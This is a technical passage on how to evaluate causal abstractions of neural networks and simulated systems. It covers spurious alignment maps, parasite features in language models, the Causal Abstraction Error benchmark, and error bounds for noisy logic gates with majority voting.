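Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas show in a simulation that the choice of measure matters. The detailed model has twelve variables, including smoking, coughing, fatigue and car accidents. The simple model has smoking and a two-valued health index that summarizes coughing and fatigue. A program tried every definition of the index with each of three candidate sets of probabilities and picked the best combination for each measure.

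The combination with the best consistency had an error of 0.029. The two models gave almost the same probability that the index would be 1, about 60% for non-smokers and 80% for smokers. But this index puts people who have both symptoms in the same class as people who have neither. The combination with the least information loss had an error of 0.160, and its index is 1 only for people with both symptoms, which is a much more natural summary.

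The researchers then used each index to predict car accidents, which in the detailed model depend on fatigue:

| Probability of an accident | Non-smokers | Smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed model | 68% | 77% |
| Using the index with the best consistency | 26% | 34% |
| Using the index with the least information loss | 43% | 68% |

Even the better index is far off for non-smokers. Part of the error may come from assuming that moving from the high-level model to the low-level one spreads probability evenly, which the researchers say may have no physical meaning. Rischel and Weichwald avoid this assumption by asking the modeller to state the probabilities of the low-level interventions.

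### Maps that fit any network

In research on neural networks, the abstraction map itself can produce a low error that reveals little about the network. A distributed interchange intervention changes the coordinates of the network's internal state, then swaps part of it. Researchers usually allow only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction permits any change of coordinates that can be undone. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call this change of coordinates an alignment map and ask what happens if it is unrestricted.

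Their theorem concerns a network and an algorithm that give the same answer to every ordinary input. Suppose also that

- the possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can,
- two different inputs never produce the same internal state in any layer,
- in every layer, each possible answer has some internal state that leads to it,
- the network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a coordinate of its own, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.

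Then there is an alignment map for which every interchange intervention succeeds. The algorithm can have any internal steps at all.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable. They prove that a transformer, the usual design for language models, meets the second with probability 1 if it is randomly initialized and its activations are exact real numbers. The third can fail for a language model with a large vocabulary, but this seems rare in practice.

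The small AND network that failed six of its 32 swaps illustrates the idea of the proof. We can number its four inputs from 1 to 4 and give each internal state two new coordinates, both equal to its input's number: (1, 1) for True, True; (2, 2) for True, False; (3, 3) for False, True; and (4, 4) for False, False. Either coordinate then identifies the whole input. The first coordinate stands for V₁, the variable that copies the first of the input's two values.

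One of the failed swaps had the source (True, False) and the base (False, True). In the new coordinates, this swap produces (2, 3). No ordinary run produces that pair, so we can translate it back into any activations not already taken. The algorithm outputs True after this swap, so we choose activations of 1 and 1, which make the network output True. We can treat the other eleven mixed pairs the same way, and every swap of V₁ then succeeds.

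A rival algorithm would do just as well. Suppose its internal variable records whether the two inputs are equal, and it outputs True if they are equal and the first input is True. This also computes AND. Swapping the first coordinate from (False, False) into (True, False) gives (4, 2). The original algorithm then outputs False and the rival outputs True, and we can choose activations to match either. The success comes from a lookup table that we wrote knowing what the algorithm would output.

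The full proof builds such a table layer by layer. Codes and free activations never run out, because there are no more possible states than whole numbers, and there are far more real numbers than whole numbers.

### Perfect scores on untrained language models

The theorem proves only that these maps exist. To see whether training can find them, Sutter and colleagues used small reversible neural networks as alignment maps and compared them with rotations.

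They began with the task of comparing two pairs of objects. They compared a trained three-layer network with the algorithm that first checks each pair. Scores with linear maps dropped substantially in the third layer. Earlier researchers had also seen this drop, which suggests that the network no longer stores the two intermediate results there. With the nonlinear maps, scores were nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex nonlinear map still scored over 80% on a network with random weights, compared with about 50% for guessing.

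The exception was an algorithm that stores an exact copy of the first object. Its score stayed near 50% with every kind of map. A map trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples, but one trained on 1,280,000 scored no higher than 55% even on its own training data. The researchers concluded that the map was too small to hold the lookup table that the theorem describes.

The second task used Pythia, a family of language models that researchers can examine at many stages of training. A text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. The results for swaps in the middle layer were as follows:

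- Randomly initialized models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, reached a perfect score with nonlinear maps.
- The two smallest models never learned the task. After training, the nonlinear maps still aligned them with the algorithm, but less accurately than before training.
- The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training began.
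- Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and linear maps came close to one only at the end.

The theorem does not cover the untrained models, because they don't give the right answers to ordinary inputs. Their scores are probably perfect because interchange accuracy measures only the network's output after a swap, so the map can supply the right answer during the swap, regardless of what the network would have output by itself.

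### Three replies to the theorem

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps, to which the theorem does not apply. This assumes that networks store the relevant information linearly, which is a widespread but unestablished hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues point to studies in which language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A search limited to linear maps may miss a variable that a network stores nonlinearly. Researchers also can't easily use such a search to test the hypothesis, because the search relies on it.

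A second possibility is to penalize a map's score for its complexity. The Pythia results give this some support. The eight-layer map scores the same throughout training, but the simplest map that achieves a perfect score becomes simpler as the model learns the task, which seems to reflect something about the network. However, somebody has to decide how much accuracy an extra layer is worth. Researchers had the same debate about probes, which are small classifiers that predict a variable from a network's internal state. A complex probe can learn to compute the variable itself, even if the network never uses it. Researchers proposed comparing a probe with one trained on an arbitrary task, plotting accuracy against complexity, or measuring the length of the shortest description, but they never agreed on one method.

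The third reply is to test the map on inputs not used to fit it. The perfect scores on untrained models already come from held-out inputs, so this is not enough if the new inputs resemble the old ones. But when the training and test texts shared no names, the map failed to generalize and the score was low, as in the Alpaca study's transfer tests on an untrained network.

This reply requires a judgement about which changes should make no difference. New names seem a fair test of an algorithm that depends only on the order of names. But a network could use that algorithm for common names and something else for rare ones. A map fitted to common names would then fail on rare ones without being spurious.

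Sutter and colleagues recommend using linear maps when there is reason to think that the network stores the variable linearly, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity. They note that the scores of linear maps follow Pythia's own performance more closely than those of nonlinear maps do, which might seem to support the linear hypothesis, but say they cannot justify this intuition formally.

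### Reading one feature and changing another

Even linear maps can produce a spurious success. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when a network's internal state has both a discriminative direction and a steering direction. The states of different inputs separate along the discriminative direction according to some feature. Moving the state along the steering direction changes the network's output predictably. A map can join the two directions into an apparent variable, called a parasite feature, even though the network doesn't use one to control the other.

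Swapping one coordinate under a linear map always has the form

new state = base + (r · (source − base)) × w

The swap reads the two states along the direction r and moves the base along w. These directions are the same for a rotation but can differ for other linear maps, as long as r · w = 1.

Suppose a language model's state after the subject of a sentence has two coordinates. The first is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and has no effect on the verb. The verb is plural if the second coordinate is positive and singular if it is negative. Both subjects are singular, so their states are (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Take r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), with "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source. The difference along r is 2, so the swap adds 2w = (2, 2) to the base state, moving it from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), and the verb becomes plural. It looks as if the model makes verbs plural after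 feminine subjects, which is not a rule of English and never happens in the model without the swap.

A rotation reduces this risk but does not remove it. If the two directions are at right angles, the rotation can move the state along the steering direction by at most half the difference it reads. In the example, this moves "the man" to (0, 0), on the boundary between singular and plural. If the first coordinates were −3 and 3 instead, the move would make the verb plural.

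Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map of this kind exists whenever the two directions exist and the classes are compact enough. The map has to magnify the difference between the classes until it pushes the state across the steering boundary. If the states within a class are too spread out, the same magnification will also push some of them across when source and base belong to the same class. For rotations they prove a similar theorem with stricter conditions. (For same-class swaps, the proofs show only that the output stays as it was. They therefore also need the network's ordinary answers to match the algorithm, which is not true of the gender rule.)

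### Parasites in real language models

Sutter, Yao and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations in their experiments. Each map rotates the state, applies a general linear map to just two of the new coordinates, and swaps one of those two.

The researchers first tried the gender rule on the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, fitting the map to 400 pairs of sentences and testing it on 50 others. With this map, swapping the subject's gender strongly affected the verb. The same was true in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2, where a swap in the best layer multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 medium, the figure was about 12 for both kinds of map. The researchers leave open whether ordinary rotations find parasites in that model.

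The gender rule does little harm because nobody would seriously propose it. The second case is more worrying because the hypothesis is plausible. Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, so it is natural to guess that it has an internal variable for whether to carry a one. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which needs no carrying, replacing the base's value of that variable with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps appeared to find one.

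Three further tests suggest that this variable is a parasite:

- **Other numbers.** Carrying should change the answer by 10. The researchers asked the search to make the same swap change it by 1, 2 and so on up to 9. It succeeded in at least 96.6% of cases for every one of these numbers, although no sensible method of addition works that way.
- **A map of the outputs.** They moved states to every point of the plane formed by the two special coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Ordinary inputs with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. For a genuine feature, the agreement of verbs with singular and plural subjects, the inputs lay inside the regions that produced the matching verbs.
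- **Removal.** Deleting the plane from the network's state reduced its accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

The drop after removal is slightly larger than for random planes. But about 45% of two-digit additions involve a carry if all digits are equally likely, so a network that relied on this plane should have done much worse. The researchers caution that networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. A small drop is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that the network doesn't need the plane.

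Testing on new inputs does not expose a parasite, though it did expose the lookup tables. In another experiment, Llama classified the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" as positive or negative. The map made the topic, food or entertainment, control the answer. Swapping the topic made the intended answer 37 times more probable relative to the other one, even though the nouns and adjectives in the test sentences had not occurred in training. This is expected, because the network does distinguish food from entertainment and does have a direction that controls sentiment. Since both generalize to new words, the false connection between them does too.

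Researchers disagree about whether such connections are always false. In 2024, Makelov and others described a similar illusion, in which a swap reads from a direction that has no effect on the output. Wu and others replied that using such a direction is not wrong in itself, because a faithful early representation need not line up with what later layers use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues argue that the problem is combining directions that operate independently, but they define "independently" only informally. Everyone can agree about gender and verb number, but carrying is harder to judge because a carry ought to affect the tens digit, and judging it depends on the three tests.

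They therefore propose a set of checks rather than a new measure. They don't want researchers to give up flexible maps, because networks may well use representations that rotations cannot capture. They also note that finding a parasite doesn't rule out a real carry variable, which the network might store nonlinearly.

### Interpreting an error figure

Researchers usually report the smallest error that their search found. Allowing more maps can lower this minimum but never raise it, since the old maps remain available. Making the high-level model coarser can lower it too. Merging two values of an effect, in both the high-level prediction and the translated low-level result, cannot increase the Jensen–Shannon distance between the prediction and the result, and merging all the values makes it zero.

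Interpreting an error figure therefore requires knowing which class of maps the researchers searched and what information the high-level model keeps. A perfect score on the task with Juana and Kristi is no evidence about the network if it comes from an eight-layer map, because that map scores equally well on the untrained network. A linear map's nearly perfect score on the trained model is better evidence, although it still needs the checks for parasites. An error of 0 would be an achievement for a model that predicts the risk of cancer for smokers and non-smokers, but the one-variable model has an error of 0 by definition.

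## Ten simulated systems with known answers: a test of the measures

Nobody knows for certain how Llama adds two numbers, so researchers could judge its apparent carry variable only by indirect tests. An error measure is easier to check on a system whose correct high-level model is already known. Méloux and colleagues built ten such systems, deliberately broke each one, and recorded which of more than thirty measures could distinguish the intact versions from the broken ones. They also proposed their own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE).

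### The systems and their broken versions

One of the ten is the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor. They could observe every part of it but failed to recover how it works at a higher level. The table gives one broken version of each system.

| System | Low-level model | High-level model | One broken version |
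|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 particles that attract and repel each other | ideal gas law, or a refinement of it | the gas is too dense for the ideal gas law |
| Predators and prey | individual animals | equations for the two population sizes | prey breed 1.5 times too fast in the equations |
| Heat in one dimension | 1,000 randomly moving particles | heat equation | heat never spreads in the equation |
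| Heat in two dimensions | a 16-by-16 lattice of vibrations | heat equation | heat spreads ten times too fast in the equation |
| Magnet | atoms with magnetic spins | spins on a rigid grid | the spins influence each other twice as strongly in the high-level model |
| Transformer | a network compiled from a program that ranks numbers | the program | the program ranks in reverse order |
| Gene network | gene activity in six cells of a fly embryo | a signal from one cell switches on a gene in its neighbours | the map reads cells that are not neighbours |
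| Adder | single wires | numbers from 0 to 3 | the high-level model uses OR instead of XOR |
| Transistor circuit | voltages | bits | the high-level model uses OR instead of XOR |
| MOS 6502 | transistors or gates | gates or instructions | one bit of the main register is stuck at 0 |

(XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. OR also gives 1 when both are.)

The fault can be in the high-level model (as in the adder), the abstraction map (as in the gene network), or the low-level system (as in the processor). Some faults are subtle. One version of the predator–prey system replaces fixed birth rates with random births with the same average, so only the variation is wrong.

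The abstraction map transforms the variables much more in some systems than in others. In the transistor circuit, it turns voltages into bits. For the gas, the simulator calculates pressure, volume and temperature from the particles, and the map only copies them. The three models of the 6502 share the same registers, which hold numbers from 0 to 255, and the tests set and compare only those registers, never intervening on individual transistors.

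### More than thirty measures

Most of the rival measures do not involve interventions inside the system. Observational measures, such as the mean squared error, compare the two models' outputs on ordinary inputs. Functional measures compare how the outputs respond when the inputs change. Information-theoretic measures test, for example, whether a simple classifier can read the high-level variables from the system's internal state. The causal measures include interchange accuracy and the CAE.

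The CAE is an average over randomly chosen interventions, and it has two versions. The top-down version starts by drawing a high-level intervention y. It then draws a low-level intervention x that carries out y, and a context u:

CAE↓ = average over y, x and u of d(τ(M_L(u, x)), M_H(τ_U(u), y))

For the AND gate, this could mean drawing A ← 1 and then applying 4.7 volts to the first input wire. This is the last error formula of Beckers and colleagues with an average over high-level interventions instead of a maximum, and with the context map fixed in advance. The bottom-up version draws the low-level intervention directly and translates it upwards:

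CAE↑ = average over x and u of d(τ(M_L(u, x)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(x)))

In both versions, a program picks how many variables to set, then which ones, then their values. Many tests therefore set several variables at once.

Both versions are zero for the same abstractions, but otherwise they can differ. In the gene network, bottom-up sampling often picks activity levels close to the boundary between "on" and "off", while top-down sampling stays away from it. Near the boundary, a little noise changes the translation, which makes a valid model look worse.

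Méloux and colleagues prove that the CAE of two successive simplifications is at most the sum of their separate errors, if d is the total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event). If the error is averaged over interventions, randomly drawn high-level interventions, when carried out in the middle model, must also produce each middle-level intervention as often as it occurs in the middle model's own test. This condition excludes the earlier case, in which the middle model is wrong about one intervention in a hundred and the high-level model always uses that one.

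### The cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.15

To compare the measures, the researchers converted them all to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means no error. They set two cut-offs after looking at the scores for the intact and broken versions. A good measure should give a valid abstraction a score of at most 0.10 and an invalid one a score of at least 0.15.

These cut-offs are not a general standard for abstractions. The researchers derived them from the same scores they then graded, so a new set of systems would have been a fairer test. The cut-offs also depend on the conversion to a common scale. Suppose an explanation leaves 15% of the variance in the output unexplained and its predictions are not systematically too high or too low. One observational measure halves the unexplained share and gives 0.075, which counts as valid. Another uses the share itself, 0.15, which counts as invalid.

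Simple models of real systems also become invalid gradually. In a separate study of the gas, the CAE of the ideal gas law rose steadily with density, from about 0.02 in a thin gas to about 1 in a dense one. Nothing special happens to the gas where the CAE passes 0.10 or 0.15. Whether an error of 0.12 is acceptable depends on what someone wants to calculate.

In the same study, the CAE worked well as a measure of how wrong a law was. When the researchers changed the law so that pressure grew with a power of the temperature, the error was near zero for the correct power of 1, about 0.7 for a power of 0.5 and about 0.42 for 1.5. When they varied the temperature, the ideal gas law was most accurate near the temperature where attraction and repulsion between the particles cancel out, as expected from physics.

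They also compared the ideal gas law with the Van der Waals equation, which corrects for the particles' size and attraction. It stayed accurate up to higher densities. For a thin gas, they describe the Van der Waals equation as slightly better in most conditions, but their figures show this for only one of three calculations. Its error was lower for pressure (0.014 against 0.023) but higher for volume (0.052 against 0.040) and temperature (0.044 against 0.028). Each evaluation used only ten samples, so such small differences may not mean much.

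Across the benchmark, the causal abstraction measures did best. They applied to all the systems, while some other measures worked only for systems that change over time or have a finite number of states. They were also the most likely to score a randomly chosen broken version worse than a randomly chosen intact one, a statistic that doesn't depend on the cut-offs. Several functional and information-theoretic measures gave high errors even to valid abstractions. However, the researchers lacked the computing time to use enough samples for one of these, the Sobol indices, on several systems, and they warn against concluding that it is uninformative.

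### Two faults that ordinary inputs don't reveal

Simply comparing outputs can expose many of the broken versions in the table. For a harder test, Méloux and colleagues designed six small pairs of models whose faults appear only under particular interventions.

The XOR leak is one of them. In the high-level model, X determines M and M determines Y, and all three are bits with the same value. The low-level model has matching bits x, m and y, and two further bits, a and b, which are unmapped. In the valid version, a and b have no effect. In the broken version,

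y = m OR (a XOR b)

Both a and b normally stay at 0, so y equals m, and setting x or m to any value doesn't reveal the fault. But if m is 0 and an experimenter sets just one of a and b to 1, y becomes 1, while the high-level model still predicts 0. Setting both to 1 has no effect, so an experimenter who always changed them together would never find the fault. When m is 1, y is 1 whatever the values of a and b. If a and b take random values and m is 0 half of the time, a quarter of the tests expose the fault.

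In another pair, the high-level model has the wrong causal structure. The low-level equations are m = 2x + 1 and y = 1.5m + 0.5, so x affects y only through m. In the high-level model, X affects M and Y separately, with M = 2X + 1 and Y = 3X + 2. The two models agree for every x as long as nobody sets the middle variable directly, because 1.5(2x + 1) + 0.5 = 3x + 2. When x is 1, for example, both give 3 for the middle variable and 5 for the output. If we keep x at 1 and set the middle variable to 7, the low-level output becomes 11, but the high-level model still predicts 5.

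### Which measures caught which faults

For each fault, the researchers computed every measure 100 times on the valid version and 100 times on the broken one, and checked whether the scores differed significantly. A measure can pass this test with a small but consistent difference, even if both scores are below 0.10.

The table gives the results for the causal abstraction measures. The reported results for interchange accuracy do not match those that follow from the models' equations, so the table gives both.

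| Fault | Interchange accuracy, as reported | Interchange accuracy, from the equations | CAE without disturbing unmapped variables | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unmapped resource affects the number of prey | missed | missed | missed | caught |
| XOR leak | missed | missed | missed | caught |
| Wrong middle value, corrected further on | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| Middle variable wrongly affects the output | caught | caught | caught | caught |
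| Wrong only in a state that never normally occurs | caught | missed | caught | caught |
| Middle variable wrongly has no effect on the output | missed | caught | caught | caught |

Méloux and colleagues first write that interchange accuracy catches only the fourth and fifth faults, and later that they exclude it because it misses the third and sixth. These statements are compatible. Of the faults that interchange accuracy misses, the third and sixth are the ones the CAE catches even without disturbing unmapped variables.

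But the equations lead to a different result for the last two rows. The sixth fault is the wrong causal structure. With 1 as the base input and 3 as the source, the swap copies the source's middle value, 7, into the base run. The real output becomes 11 while the high-level model predicts 5, so interchange accuracy should detect this fault.

In the fifth pair, the middle variable can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, but the inputs produce only 0 or 2. The real output is 1 if the middle variable is at least 2, and the high-level model wrongly puts the threshold at 1. The two outputs differ only when the middle variable is 1. A swap copies a value that some input produces, so it should never reveal this error. The top-down CAE does reveal it, because it draws all four values. An accidental exchange of the last two results would explain the mismatch. Interchange accuracy catches two of the six faults whether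 or not the results were exchanged.

None of the observational, functional or information-theoretic measures caught the faults consistently, which is unsurprising because the researchers designed the faults not to show up on ordinary inputs. The comparison also gives little information about other causal measures. The researchers discuss causal abstraction results only for interchange accuracy and versions of the CAE, not for the worst-case measures of Beckers and colleagues or Rischel and Weichwald.

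### Disturbing the parts that should not matter

Only the full CAE detects the unmapped resource and the XOR leak. In some of its tests, the program also overwrites the unmapped variables. It replaces bits with random bits, changes whole numbers by at most 1, and adds normally distributed noise to continuous variables. Nothing in the high-level model corresponds to these changes, so its prediction stays the same, and any effect they have on the translated low-level result adds to the error.

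The evidence that this matters comes mainly from the two small models built to show it. Most of the ten larger systems have no unmapped variables, so their full and reduced CAE differ only by sampling noise. The gene network is an exception. The paper lists the adder as a second exception in one appendix but describes it as having no unmapped variables in another.

Systems as complicated as the transistor circuit have no unmapped variables because the researchers label some variables "internal" instead. These include the wires inside the circuit, which have no high-level counterpart and which the program never disturbs. This exemption is necessary because clamping an internal wire can change the output of a working gate, as the AND gate showed. The modeller decides whether to label a wire internal, meaning part of the mechanism, or unmapped, meaning irrelevant. A modeller who labels a and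 b internal will not find the XOR leak.

In neural networks, the supposedly irrelevant part can be almost the whole system. Researchers often attribute a behaviour to a circuit, a small set of components and connections, and test that claim by replacing the signals from everything else. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a related method called causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis.

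Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that the result can depend heavily on the replacement signals. They made variants of published circuits by exchanging some components for others, keeping the size the same. They checked whether the usual score, which compares the circuit's output probabilities with the full network's, ranked the variant that did better on new prompts higher. In one task, a language model must complete a range of years with a later year. The score ranked the worse variant higher in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement signals came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were all zeros.

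Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to the unusual inputs that the circuit's components receive during the test. They selected 100 cases in which the score kept ranking the worse circuit higher, and restoring some of the original signals reversed the ranking in 96. However, their check on new prompts also replaces the signals from outside the circuit, always with signals from other prompts, so it is closer to one of the compared methods than to the others.

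The CAE can have a similar problem. In the fifth pair of small models, disturbing unmapped variables sometimes pushed the system towards states it never normally reaches. This raised the error of the valid version and made the broken one harder to recognise. *InterpBench* (2024) offers networks for studying such effects, trained to follow a known circuit and to prevent everything outside that circuit from affecting the output.

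### How many interventions it takes to find a fault

In most systems, about 30 sampled interventions were enough for the CAE to distinguish the broken version from the intact one almost every time. The gas needed more because its simulation results vary more.

The number is low because most of the broken models are wrong much of the time. Suppose instead that a model is wrong in only a fraction p of tests. One test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, this must be no more than 0.05, so

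n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator, ln(1 − p), is about −p, so n is about 3/p. If half of all tests disturb a and b, and a quarter of those expose the XOR leak, p is 1/8. The approximation then gives 24 tests, compared with 23 from the exact formula.

Méloux and colleagues tested how the number of interventions needed to detect a fault grows by compiling transformers that rank the numbers in a sequence of length ℓ, with ℓ from 2 to 15. The correct rank of a number is how many others are smaller. The broken high-level model is wrong only when the first number is the smallest, in which case it gives that number the highest rank instead of 0. With distinct random numbers, this happens in 1/ℓ of sequences. As expected, the number of interventions needed for a 95% detection rate grew in proportion to ℓ. The researchers conclude that the number needed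 depends on how rare the fault is, not on the size of the network.

They give the required number as about 2.5ℓ, but the approximation above gives 3ℓ. The exact formula gives about 2.5ℓ for sequences of length 3, 2.8ℓ for length 10 and 2.9ℓ for length 15. At length 15, 2.5ℓ rounds up to 38 tests, which have only a 93% chance of including a failure, and a 95% chance takes 44 tests. As sequences get longer, the chance of finding the fault with 2.5ℓ tests falls towards 92%.

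The number of tests needed becomes a serious problem for very rare faults. If a processor adds incorrectly for only one pair of 8-bit numbers, p is 1/65,536, and an evaluator who picks pairs at random needs nearly 200,000 tests.

Testing 30 interventions is also not enough to show that a new model is good. The experiments compared each broken version with an intact one, but a researcher with only one candidate explanation has no intact version for comparison. If 30 random tests all succeed, the failure rate could still be almost 10%, since a model that fails 10% of the time would pass all 30 with probability 0.9^30, or about 0.04.

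Certifying a model usually takes more tests, especially when its true score is close to the required one. Asiaee certified simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits, using a statistical method that lets the evaluator check the results at any time and stop early. A version that agreed with the original in 99% of swaps took 64 tests to certify at 90% or better, and one that agreed in about 92% took 4,725. The method needs fewer tests when the scores vary little. A simpler method that ignores the observed variation needed 1,141 tests for the first version and could not certify the second within 10,000.

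Testing can also focus on likely failures, but this helps more with finding faults than with certifying good models. In Asiaee's experiment, this focus roughly doubled the number of tests needed to certify the better version, from 64 to 131.

### Limits of the benchmark

All the high-level models in the benchmark are deterministic, so the results don't show how well the CAE works when both models involve chance and someone has to match their contexts, as with the coins that control the lamp. The gas simulation is random, but in that case the researchers compare distributions of results.

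They also supply the abstraction map for every system. The CAE tests a given pair of models with a given map, so it doesn't solve the problem of unrestricted maps that fit almost any network. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that separate groups of variables, tests of unmapped variables and interventions on several variables at once make a contrived map less likely to pass, but don't rule it out. The CAE also doesn't penalize the uninformative one-variable model, as long as its variable covers the whole system.

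The general definition of the CAE allows the largest error in place of the average, but all the experiments use the average. If each test is scored as right or wrong, a model that fails in one case out of 15 has an error of about 0.07, which is below the cut-off for a valid abstraction even though the model always fails in the same situation.

The researchers who designed the CAE also chose the systems, the faults and the cut-offs. Two of the six hidden faults involve unmapped variables, which the CAE tests but interchange accuracy does not. The researchers have released their code and suggest that future versions include systems from other groups and possibly blind evaluations.

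## A noisy logic gate and a flawed divider

Two faulty AND gates show how the measures treat random and systematic faults differently. Gate A computes AND but flips its output 1 percent of the time, whatever the inputs. Gate B, the one with the burnt-out transistor, always outputs 0, so it is wrong only when both inputs are 1. For both gates, the high-level model is plain Boolean AND, and a wrong output counts as a distance of 1.

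### The errors of the two gates

The worst-case error is 1 for both gates. Gate A reaches it whenever its output flips, and gate B whenever both inputs are 1.

Beckers and colleagues calculate expected error by averaging the error over contexts for each intervention, then taking the largest average. Gate A has an expected error of 0.01 for every input. Gate B's expected error depends on where the inputs come from. If an experimenter may set them, the worst intervention sets both to 1, and the error is 1. If nobody intervenes and the surrounding circuit supplies all four input combinations with equal probability, the error is ¼ × 1 = 0.25.

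For the Jensen–Shannon distance, we compare the probabilities of a right and a wrong output. These are 1 and 0 in the Boolean model, 0.99 and 0.01 for gate A, and 0.995 and 0.005 for the average of the two. The divergence is therefore

½ × log₂(1/0.995) + ½ × [0.99 × log₂(0.99/0.995) + 0.01 × log₂(0.01/0.005)]
= ½ × 0.0072 + ½ × (−0.0072 + 0.0100) = 0.0050

and its square root is 0.071. For gate B with both inputs set to 1, the model and the gate never give the same output, so the distance is 1. If the inputs are random and we compare them together with the output, a sample reveals its source only when both inputs are 1. That happens a quarter of the time, which gives a divergence of 0.25 and a distance of 0.5.

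The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on which distribution is the reference. With the Boolean model as the reference, gate A's divergence is log₂(1/0.99) = 0.0145 bits. With the gate as the reference, the sum contains the term 0.01 × log₂(0.01/0), which is infinite because the model assigns probability zero to an output that the gate sometimes produces. The divergence would be infinite for any nonzero flip rate.

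| Measure | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error | 1 | 1 |
| Expected error, inputs set by an experimenter | 0.01 | 1 |
| Expected error, random inputs | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance, inputs set by an experimenter | 0.071 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance, random inputs | 0.071 | 0.5 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, Boolean model as reference | 0.0145 bits | infinite |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, real gate as reference | infinite | infinite |

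In this table gate A is never worse than gate B, but other input probabilities can reverse the order. Suppose the gate belongs to an alarm that sounds when two sensors both detect smoke, which happens in one second out of a million. Gate B's expected error is then 0.000001, ten thousand times smaller than gate A's, even though an alarm with gate B will never sound. The expected error favours gate A only if the distance assigned to a missed fire is more than 10,000 times the distance assigned to a false alarm.

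### Fourteen copying gates in a row

Suppose a bit passes through 14 gates that should each copy it, but each gate independently flips it 1 percent of the time. The final output is wrong if the number of flips is odd, since two flips cancel. After one gate, the probability of a right output exceeds that of a wrong one by 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Each further gate multiplies this difference by 0.98, so after 14 gates it is 0.98¹⁴ = 0.754, and the output is wrong with probability (1 − 0.754)/2 = 0.123.

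An engineer who had tested only single gates could estimate this by adding their errors. The total variation distance is convenient for the purpose. This distance, the largest difference in the probability of any one event, equals

TV(p, q) = ½ × Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

For one copying gate, the total variation distance is ½ × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01. This distance satisfies the triangle inequality and further processing can't increase it, so the earlier proof that the sum of the gates' errors bounds the total error still applies. Fourteen gates give a bound of 0.14, slightly above the true value of 0.123 because pairs of flips can cancel. If the high-level model also predicts every intermediate wire, flips that cancel still count as errors, and the distance is 1 − 0.99¹⁴ = 0.131.

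The Jensen–Shannon distance gives a much looser bound here. For fourteen gates, the bound is 14 × 0.071 = 0.99, while the true distance between the ideal and real outputs is about 0.25. A fifteenth gate takes the bound above 1, the maximum possible distance, so it no longer rules anything out. The bound is loose because the distance is a square root. For a small flip rate ε, it is close to √(ε/2), so a gate that flips a hundred times less often is only ten times closer to the ideal, and adding the distances for many small errors gives a large total. Adding the divergences without the square root would give 0.070, just above the true 0.065, but no theorem guarantees that this sum is an upper bound, and the same shortcut failed in the room with two air conditioners.

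Even the tight bound is large for long chains. After 100 gates the output is wrong 43 percent of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. Noise margins don't prevent this, because a flipped bit arrives as a clean voltage for the wrong value.

### Voting among copies

Von Neumann's lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952, published in 1956) showed how to stop errors from accumulating by running several copies of a machine on the same input and accepting the answer that most of them give. However, the part that counts the votes is also unreliable.

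Take a majority gate, which outputs whatever at least two of its three inputs carry, and suppose that it malfunctions with probability ε. Its three inputs should all be the same, but each is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. At least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The output is wrong if either the majority or the gate is wrong, but not both, which has the probability

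η* = ε + (1 − 2ε) × (3η² − 2η³)

For example, we can build the chain of 14 copying gates three times and feed the three outputs into a majority gate that fails 1 percent of the time. Each chain is wrong with probability η = 0.123, so at least two are wrong with probability 0.042. The result is then wrong with probability 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.042 = 0.051, less than half the error of a single chain. If we build this arrangement three times and vote again, the error falls to 1.7 percent, and another round brings it to 1.1 percent. It never falls below 1 percent, because a circuit that ends in a single gate can't be more reliable than that gate.

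Repeated voting works only if ε is less than 1/6. Below that value, any starting error under one half settles at a level below one half, which is 1.03 percent when ε is 1 percent and a little over 10 percent when ε is 8 percent. At 1/6 or above, voting makes good inputs worse. When ε is 20 percent, inputs that are wrong 10 percent of the time produce an output that is wrong 22 percent of the time, and after many rounds the output is wrong about half the time.

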